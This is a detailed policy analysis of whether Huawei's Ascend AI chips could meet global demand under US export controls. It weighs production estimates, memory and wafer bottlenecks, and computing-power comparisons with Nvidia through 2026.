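# Can Huawei Fill Global AI Chip Demand if US Exports Are Restricted?

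## The claim that Huawei would replace American suppliers

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computer chips. Its Ascend AI chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to those of Nvidia, the American market leader. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and, at times, to other countries. Opponents of tight limits often make the market-share argument, which holds that foreign buyers who are refused American chips will go to Huawei instead, weakening American influence over AI.

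Much of US export policy depends on whether Huawei would replace American suppliers. If Huawei can supply whatever Nvidia does not, the United States loses revenue and influence by refusing a sale and denies the buyer very little. Otherwise, the buyer waits or goes without, and scarce computing power stays where Washington wants it. The answer depends mostly on how many chips Huawei can make and how many it can spare for export.

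Export controls have long posed a dilemma, which William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in CSIS's *Export Controls*. With too little control, adversaries get the technology, and with too much, American firms lose the revenue that pays for the next generation of it. Reinsch likens the market-share argument to one from the late 1990s, when opponents of limits on encryption exports argued that if countries were determined to buy encryption, it was better that they buy it from Americans. The parallel breaks down on supply, because encryption is largely software that a foreign rival could copy for any number of customers at almost no cost, while a rival in AI chips has to manufacture every unit it sells.

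### What Sacks and Huang have said

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, first made this argument about the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump returned from the region with agreements to supply AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In an interview covered by Fox Business in *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, Sacks said that turning these countries away would drive them towards China: "We will create a Huawei Belt and Road". The Belt and Road is China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad.

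In June, Sacks extended the warning to the whole world outside China. He told Bloomberg that if the United States restricted its sales too much, Americans would one day regret it: "All of a sudden, Huawei is everywhere". According to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, he also put Huawei at most two years behind the leading American chip designs. At the time, he said the best chips should not go to China.

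Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a larger claim that same week. He said Nvidia was a generation ahead, but that if the United States did not want to take part in China, "Huawei has got China covered, and Huawei has got everybody else covered." Sacks was describing a future danger, whereas Huang spoke in the present tense and included every market. Huang also has money at stake, as ABC News noted in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), and he complained on an earnings call in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed" to American industry.

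By July 2025 Sacks was applying the argument to China itself. Washington had just let Nvidia resume sales there of the H20, a weakened chip designed to fit the export limits. Sacks called it a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). In December Trump agreed, for the same reason, to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip though not Nvidia's newest. Within days Sacks was unsure that this would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, citing news reports, in Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought the Chinese had understood the American strategy and preferred to build up their own suppliers.

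Sacks has since left his post as AI czar. In June, Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) that Sacks estimated the United States leads China in AI by six to nine months and feared overregulation could squander the lead. Sacks has kept some standing, and CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* in September 2026.

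Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. He returned 11 days later at Trump's urging. On 1 December he told two House committees in prepared remarks that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he added, referring to the mobile-network generation in which Huawei became a leading supplier worldwide, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Two days later, in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he argued more generally, without mentioning Huawei, that America is best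 served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also asked that America get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

That falls short of "everybody else covered". Huang's December argument is about what Huawei might become if it is shielded from competition, and it offers little evidence of what the company can deliver today.

### Three versions of the argument

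These statements contain at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The boldest version of the claim is immediate replacement, meaning that Huawei can already supply the buyers whom the United States turns away. Huang's June 2025 remark, taken literally, is a claim of this kind. Current production and export figures can confirm or refute it.

The eventual replacement view is that Huawei cannot replace American suppliers yet but will within some years, and that restrictions speed this up by giving it customers, revenue and practice. Sacks's "everywhere" and Huang's protected market are both versions of this view. Assessing it requires forecasts of China's factories and memory supply, and some reason to think that American chip sales would change them. Limits on chipmaking tools complicate the assessment because they slow Huawei's suppliers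 directly, and a government can set them separately from limits on chip sales.

The lock-in argument is that even small sales abroad create lasting dependence. A customer who writes software for Ascend chips, trains engineers on them and signs up for Huawei's cloud services may find it expensive to leave. Nvidia owes much of its own strength to this effect, because developers have been writing for its programming platform, CUDA, since 2007. A few thousand chips in a key ministry might be enough to start lock-in, so Huawei's total production is not enough to determine whether it will happen.

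In an essay on the Gulf deals, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued that buying American chips ties a country to other American technology only as far as the contract requires, and that a developer can often change the AI model behind a program by editing a few lines of code. This is a fair point about models but a weaker one about chips, because changing chipmakers can require engineers to rewrite and retune a good deal of software. That difficulty would also discourage Nvidia's existing customers from leaving, which weakens the case that they would quickly switch to Huawei. The worry is strongest for governments and companies that are buying their first large AI data centre, because they have no earlier investment to protect.

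Each version of the claim also needs to specify a market. Much of the evidence for the market-share argument comes from China, where Huawei has advantages that it lacks in Brazil or Saudi Arabia. Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, contends in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that US controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so help create the rival that Washington fears. Yet Mueller also cites a $47 billion state chip fund that Beijing launched in May 2024 and official pressure on Chinese companies not to buy from Nvidia. Both might well have continued even if Washington had lifted every control, so it is hard to say how much of Huawei's position in China is due to the controls.

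Nvidia's H200 sales support this doubt. By 11 May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July, EconoTimes reported, and Nvidia said that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything its licences covered. Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China altogether in November.

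Requests on that scale suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more computing power than domestic suppliers were giving them, although a licence application is not an order. Beijing still held the purchases back, leaving its own firms short in order to build up Huawei, which gave Huawei a captive market. No third country has the same motive, so a data-centre operator in Riyadh or Jakarta would have to choose Huawei for its price, performance or availability, or for political reasons.

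### The American rules

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, to China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which most such chips need. It also drew up the AI diffusion rule, which would have set licence requirements or quotas for most of the world. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025, days before it was to take effect, and turned to deals with individual governments. It then loosened the rules on China. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such licences case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Policy has tightened again since November 2026. A new rule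 requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Bills before the Senate would go further, including one that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

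Critics of the market-share argument mostly want to keep the restrictions on both chips and chipmaking tools. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Reinsch takes a middle position. He thinks Sacks is right to want the world to use American technology, but naive to treat Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as reliable users of it.

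### How an AI chip is put together

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints the same circuit many times. The wafer is then cut into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's dies and made many of Huawei's earlier ones. Huawei now relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which makes Ascend dies on 7-nanometre-class processes, a generation of manufacturing that TSMC brought into volume production in 2018.

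Compute dies do the arithmetic, but they sit idle while waiting for data from memory. Most leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the compute dies and linked to them by a very large number of connections. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is the country's main hope for a domestic supply of HBM. For some tasks, chip designers can instead use LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory common in phones.

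Packaging joins the compute dies and memory on a shared base. This step has its own yield, and a fault can ruin working components. The finished package is called a chip, and companies count production and sales in chips. Huawei's 910C and the chips in its 950 series of 2026 each contain two compute dies, so counting dies as chips would double the estimate of Huawei's output.

Nvidia faces the same bottlenecks. ABC News, citing S&P Global Market Intelligence, reports that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep pace with demand. This weakens the revenue argument for exporting widely, because a refused sale costs Nvidia little as long as other customers will buy every chip it can make.

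### A test of supply

A chip that lacks any one of its parts is not a chip, so the scarcest component sets the limit on output:

chips made = the smallest of (working compute dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging capacity), × packaging yield

Performance per chip then turns the count into computing power. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, a model that first shipped in 2022. What remains for the rest of the world is

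computing power for export = chips made × performance per chip − what China keeps

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that Huawei has two million working dies in a year, enough for a million two-die chips, but only enough HBM for 600,000. It can then make at most 600,000 chips, and a new die factory would not raise that limit. If each chip does half the work of an H100, the year's output is 300,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese buyers take nine-tenths of that, 30,000 are left for everyone else. Of these quantities, Sacks's estimate that Huawei is two years behind in design bears only on performance per chip.

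Stockpiles can lift output above current production for a while, though Huawei can use them only once. How many chips China keeps is partly a political choice, because Beijing could export chips even when its own companies don't have enough. ChinaTalk pointed out in 2025 that any chip China shipped to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home.

This complicates the market-share argument, because buyers in Huang's two markets, China and "everybody else", compete for the same Ascends. A Chinese company that cannot get an H200 has more reason to want an Ascend, so in the short run a ban on sales to China tends to reduce what Huawei can export, while selling American chips there would tend to increase it.

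Most foreign buyers can still get American chips, so the last step is to compare the remainder with demand from only those buyers whom US rules refuse, delay or deter. That group has probably grown since November. *No Red Flags* (2026), written by Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia has told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all of which the new rule covers. It also relays reports that data-centre operators in those countries with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Some of the demand that Washington has just cut off in Southeast Asia therefore came indirectly from China, and supplying Ascend chips to a Malaysian data centre that serves a Shenzhen company would do little to win Huawei a foreign customer.

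## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The lowest came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, who told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year (Investing.com, *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025*, 2025). He said that this fell short of demand and that most or all of the chips would stay in China. He also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", because China was spending huge sums and catching up quickly.

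Three months later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put 2025 output at 805,000 chips, up from 507,000 in 2024. The 910C made up 653,000 of the 2025 total. The study called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Later counts were similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated 800,000. The market-research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China, roughly half of all shipments by Chinese vendors (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, 2026).

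Other estimates are lower. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, carried by Gulf News, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half the SemiAnalysis number. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published that December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, cited people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025. He used 800,000 only as a deliberately aggressive scenario. He also credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the SemiAnalysis study gives a similar range for 2026.

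Huawei's revenue offers a rough check. Huawei took in $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Arámburo summarised for Reuters. At 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, nearly the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far stronger B300. At 812,000, it would be about $9,200 each, which is low but believable, particularly if Huawei put some chips in its own data centres and booked no sale for them. Revenue is therefore strong evidence against a total of 200,000, but it doesn't distinguish between 400,000 and 800,000.

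A count of about 800,000 is better supported than the lower figures because IDC published its data after the year ended, while the lower figures were forecasts and plans made during the year. The agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI is weaker evidence because Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

### The dies from TSMC

Kessler and SemiAnalysis may both have been roughly right if they counted different things. Much of the silicon in Huawei's 2025 chips came from Taiwan.

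Gregory Allen, who studies AI and chips at CSIS, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that Huawei launched its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC on a 7-nanometre process, in mid-2019. Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. That year the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, leaving the company with no factory to make its competitive design. Huawei then couldn't meet the demand it had been preparing for, according to *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025).

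Huawei used shell companies to get around the ban on buying from TSMC. CSIS alleged in March 2025 that it had obtained more than two million AI dies this way (Fortune, 2025). SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through one such company, Sophgo. In October 2024, TSMC stopped shipping to a Chinese customer while it investigated how one of its chips had ended up in a Huawei product.

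Each 910C uses two dies, so TSMC's 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. The older 910B uses one die. If all the chips other than 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's 2025 count were 910Bs, Huawei used about 1.46 million dies that year. Its 2024 output, mostly 910Bs, needed another 500,000 to 760,000. Huawei therefore needed at most about 2.2 million dies over the two years, so TSMC's dies alone could have covered everything it shipped, with several hundred thousand left to allow for losses.

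SemiAnalysis includes some SMIC dies in its count, though their number can't be calculated from this arithmetic. But McGuire thought TSMC might have made the vast majority, or even all, of the dies in the 910B and 910C. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC compute dies in a 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

Kessler may therefore have been estimating what Chinese factories could produce, leaving out chips that Huawei assembled from its Taiwanese stockpile. This is an inference, because press accounts of the hearing give no method for the number. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) describes it only as what Huawei "will be able to make". He may also have had only the 910C in mind. His prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee a year later, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026),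 covered his bureau's funding and enforcement record and gave no number for Huawei.

If this reading is right, Kessler's figure is a poor guide to what Huawei could sell in 2025 and a better one to what it could make without TSMC. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of dies to run out by about June 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all" (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

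The Taiwanese route may not have closed completely. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would free SMIC's production lines for Ascends. In June 2026 David Feith, a former National Security Council official, warned senators that the rules might have a gap that let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says that the government had not been fully enforcing its earlier restrictions. A rule of 16 November 2026 again bars Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung, he explains. Nobody has published a count of the dies Huawei may have obtained in the meantime.

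### What SMIC can make

Once the Taiwanese dies are gone, Huawei's supply of silicon depends on how many wafers SMIC gives it and how many dies on each wafer work. Large dies are at a disadvantage here. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a bigger die is more likely to catch one. The simplest formula for yield is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. D × A is then the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none.

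Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using one of Huawei's phone processors, which measures 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, the defect density is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, yield would be about 35% for the 400 mm² die in the 950 series, 18% for the 665 mm² die in the 910C, and 12% for an 800 mm² die.

The 70% is an assumption, but the result is close to a reported yield. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a source who said that about 20% of SMIC's Ascend 910B dies were fully functional, or 16 of the roughly 80 that fit on a wafer, according to a passage quoted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum. Some of the other dies worked at reduced performance, but Huawei's customers had little interest in them. The figure comes from one unnamed source in early 2025, and SMIC has had well over a year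 to improve its yield since then.

Smaller dies mean more working dies per wafer, because more of them fit and a larger share of them work. In the table below, the number of Ascend 950 dies per wafer comes from a standard geometric approximation, which also gives the CSIS figure of 80 for the larger die.

| Compute die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Working dies | Two-die chips, before packaging losses |
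|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | about 14 | about 7 |
| 950 series | 400 mm² | about 140 | 35% | about 50 | about 25 |

On these assumptions, a wafer yields more than three times as many 950s as 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the die just as it was coming to depend on SMIC. The smaller die leaves less silicon in each chip for computing. Huawei has few other ways to get more from a wafer, because SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print finer circuits. Allen told the Senate that the company has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years and may stay there for years more.

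SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It also says that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That cannot be right for the 910C. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies even if every one works, and at a 20% yield they provide 320,000. The smaller 950 die would bring the number to about a million. "Millions per year" would fit, since 320,000 a month is 3.8 million working dies a year, enough for 1.9 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

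Kessler's figure looks more reasonable by the same arithmetic if it covers Chinese production alone. Making 200,000 910Cs in a year takes 400,000 working dies, or about 2,100 wafers a month at 16 good dies each. That is under 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC was giving Ascends a relatively small share of its lines at the time, because small phone processors were better business than large dies that mostly failed. If so, low output in 2025 was partly SMIC's choice, and it could reverse that choice fairly quickly.

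Huawei is also equipping its own factories. SemiAnalysis says Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, and cites reporting that these factories together could exceed SMIC's output in 2026. That forecast was for plants still under construction, and the estimates of Ascend production in 2026 don't depend on it.

### Why memory runs out first

A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in eight stacks. Chinese companies had no significant domestic source of these stacks in 2024, so they stockpiled foreign ones. SemiAnalysis counts 13 million, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped seven million of those between 2 December 2024, when Washington announced its controls on HBM, and 31 December, when companies had to comply. At eight per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

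The memory had to cover more than one year's production, and Huawei was not the only buyer. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei had enough silicon to make 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 but would make only 805,000 because it lacked the memory for more. Beijing's position in trade talks that year supports this conclusion. According to the study, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

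Patel and colleagues forecast a steep fall in Ascend production in 2026. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make only about two million stacks the following year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The silicon supply would have been enough for more than five million. Without more foreign memory, they wrote, Huawei would not be able to make even one million Ascends in 2026.

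Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. It reaches that total by adding up four supplies of memory:

| Source of memory | Model | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

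The two forecasts nearly agree on how many chips domestic HBM can support, with Epoch AI estimating 240,000 and the other 250,000 or a little more, but they reach these figures differently. Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT that needs four HBM stacks, compared with eight for the 910C, so 240,000 chips use only about a million stacks before losses. It also assumes that CXMT expands its HBM lines through the year and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend, so much of the new capacity comes too late to increase 2026 output.

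Estimates of Huawei's memory stockpile differ. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million. It subtracts about 7.6 million for chips made in late 2024 and 2025, assuming a fifth were lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs after the same losses. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, for a total of 430,000.

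The biggest difference is the 950PR, which SemiAnalysis did not foresee. Huawei published the roadmap that included it ten days after the SemiAnalysis study appeared. Epoch AI infers that the chip uses LPDDR rather than HBM, because its memory bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered LPDDR and dismissed it as unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, and Huawei aims it at the part of that work that depends least on bandwidth.

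If Epoch AI is right, SemiAnalysis was wrong about the total number of chips but largely right that HBM is the bottleneck. Only 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips would use HBM, slightly fewer than Huawei made in 2025, so all of the growth would come from a chip that doesn't use it.

### How firm the 2026 figure is

Some of Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips rests on weak evidence. The group calls its estimate of smuggled HBM "highly speculative". It assumes that unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, came from illicit HBM sales, and converts that revenue to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. About 230,000 chips depend on this estimate, counting the part of the stockpile that smuggling preserved. Another 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Huawei planned to launch the 950DT only in the fourth quarter, so a delay of a few months would push most of them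 into 2027. Without any 950DTs, the year's total would be about 1.2 million.

The figure of 750,000 950PR chips is Huawei's own target, which Moolenaar told his committee the company had "proudly announced." Epoch AI notes that its median estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But the Journal's figure also reflects Huawei's expectations, so it adds little independent support.

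Every chip in Epoch AI's mix has two compute dies, so 1.5 million chips would need three million dies. Huawei's plan, as Bloomberg described it in September 2025, was for at most 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips. Either Huawei has since raised its plans considerably or 1.5 million is too high. SMIC could probably supply the extra dies. At the yields in the table above, and with a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, the 1.5 million chips would take about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of SMIC's expected capacity.

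In April, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, made a more cautious forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, with more than half (over 1.06 million) coming from Huawei. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) lists low yields and an unstable supply of HBM among the constraints. Its definition of "high-end" seems narrower than IDC's. Its growth rate of 136% implies that Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 such chips in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million of all kinds.

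Huawei's orders also suggest growth. Based on orders it already had by May, Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, at least 60% more than in 2025. Most of those orders were for the 950PR, which had entered mass production in March. For 1.5 million chips, almost 90% more than in 2025, to bring in $12 billion, the average price would have to fall to about $8,000, which is plausible if half of them use cheaper memory.

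A range of 1.1 to 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 best fits the available evidence, which so far consists of plans, models and order books. IDC's numbers for 2025 did not appear until April 2026, and a comparable count for 2026 will probably take as long. In September, Huawei acknowledged at its annual Connect conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

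## How much computing power the chips add up to, now and by 2030

One Ascend chip does much less work than one current Nvidia chip, so comparing output requires weighting each chip by its performance. Chipmakers state speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of calculations per second, and the figure depends on the number format. FP4 uses four bits per number instead of the eight in FP8, which roughly doubles the speed but lowers the precision. Memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s), limits how fast data can reach the compute dies.

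### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with double the computing power of the last. The dates and speeds below come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* by Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen. The memory figures for the 960 and 970 come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and those for the 950PR from Epoch AI.

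| Chip | Date planned in 2025 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

PR chips are for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. DT chips are for training and for decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer piece by piece. Decoding needs more memory bandwidth than prefill because the chip has to read the model from memory again for each piece.

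As late as April, slides from Huawei (2026) listed the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. On 17 September the company split it into two chips and brought both forward. It now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 is still due in 2028, and a 980 will follow in 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

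The 960PR will also be faster than planned, at least at FP4. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports twice the expected FP4 performance, which would be about 8 PFLOPS if the expectation was the 2025 roadmap. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips that reach 120,000 PFLOPS, or 7.7 PFLOPS per chip, which is consistent with that estimate if the rating is for FP4. FP8 performance seems unchanged. The new 4,096-chip system delivers 8,000 PFLOPS at FP8, or about 2 PFLOPS per chip, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026).

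Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. It had also promised to open up CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, by the end of 2025, and has since released many of the components as open source. Its largest machine is further behind. Xu promised a system of up to 8,192 950DTs for the fourth quarter of 2026. The version Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, and in September the company said that large-scale commercial use of its 950 systems had begun, according to *华为“韬定律”新进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The 950DT was also due in the fourth quarter, so the September statement came too early to show whether the chip or the full-size machine arrived on time.

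### Chip against chip

Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, 6.75 times as much as Huawei's 950. At FP8, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which may be the better measure for decoding. The 950DT has 4 TB/s, which is half the B300's 8 TB/s and slightly more than an H100's. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 performance per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar.

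That tie may already be out of date. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the chip cost $20,000 before the increase, it now costs $32,000, and Nvidia offers 5.4 times as much FP4 performance and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) summarizes McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which found that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI reached almost the same figure, 17.5 times, which matches the ratio of 35 PFLOPS for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, to 2 PFLOPS for Huawei's 950.

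Both forecasts predate Huawei's new schedule. A 960DT with 4 PFLOPS in early 2027 would reduce Rubin's lead to a little under nine times, and a 960PR with 8 PFLOPS would reduce it to between four and five times. The forecast of a 17-fold lead therefore looks too high for most of 2027, though the 960DT would be further behind Rubin than the 950 is behind the B300.

### The total for 2026

To convert Huawei's output into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1.979 PFLOPS. That makes a 950 worth 0.51 H100s. The older 910C has no FP8 mode, so Epoch AI compares the two chips at 16 bits, where the H100 reaches 0.989 PFLOPS. Huawei rates a system of 384 910Cs at 300 PFLOPS, or 0.78 each, which makes a 910C worth about 0.79 H100s. The 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 then add up as follows:

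(1,070,000 × 0.51) + (430,000 × 0.79) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Each 950 counts as fewer H100-equivalents than the 910C it replaces, partly because Huawei shrank the compute dies. As a result, computing power rises by only about half in 2026, although the number of chips nearly doubles. The 2025 total is a little under 600,000 H100-equivalents, based on the same method applied to SemiAnalysis's chip count, with each single-die 910B treated as half a 910C. If every 950DT were delayed until 2027, the 2026 total would be about 720,000.

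Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s per chip. Huawei's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

Feith gave senators a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. To compare this with Epoch AI's estimate, one can count each FP4 calculation as half an FP8 one, which makes a B300 worth about 3.4 H100s:

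| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei, in H100-equivalents | Compared with | Huawei as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Nvidia, 23 million | 3.8% |
| IFP | 210,000 to 550,000 | all US production, 23.5 million | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | Nvidia, 23 million | 0.5% |

A different conversion rate would change IFP's totals in H100s but not its percentages. IFP and Epoch AI disagree mostly about Huawei, since their American totals are close even though IFP counts every US company and Epoch AI counts only Nvidia.

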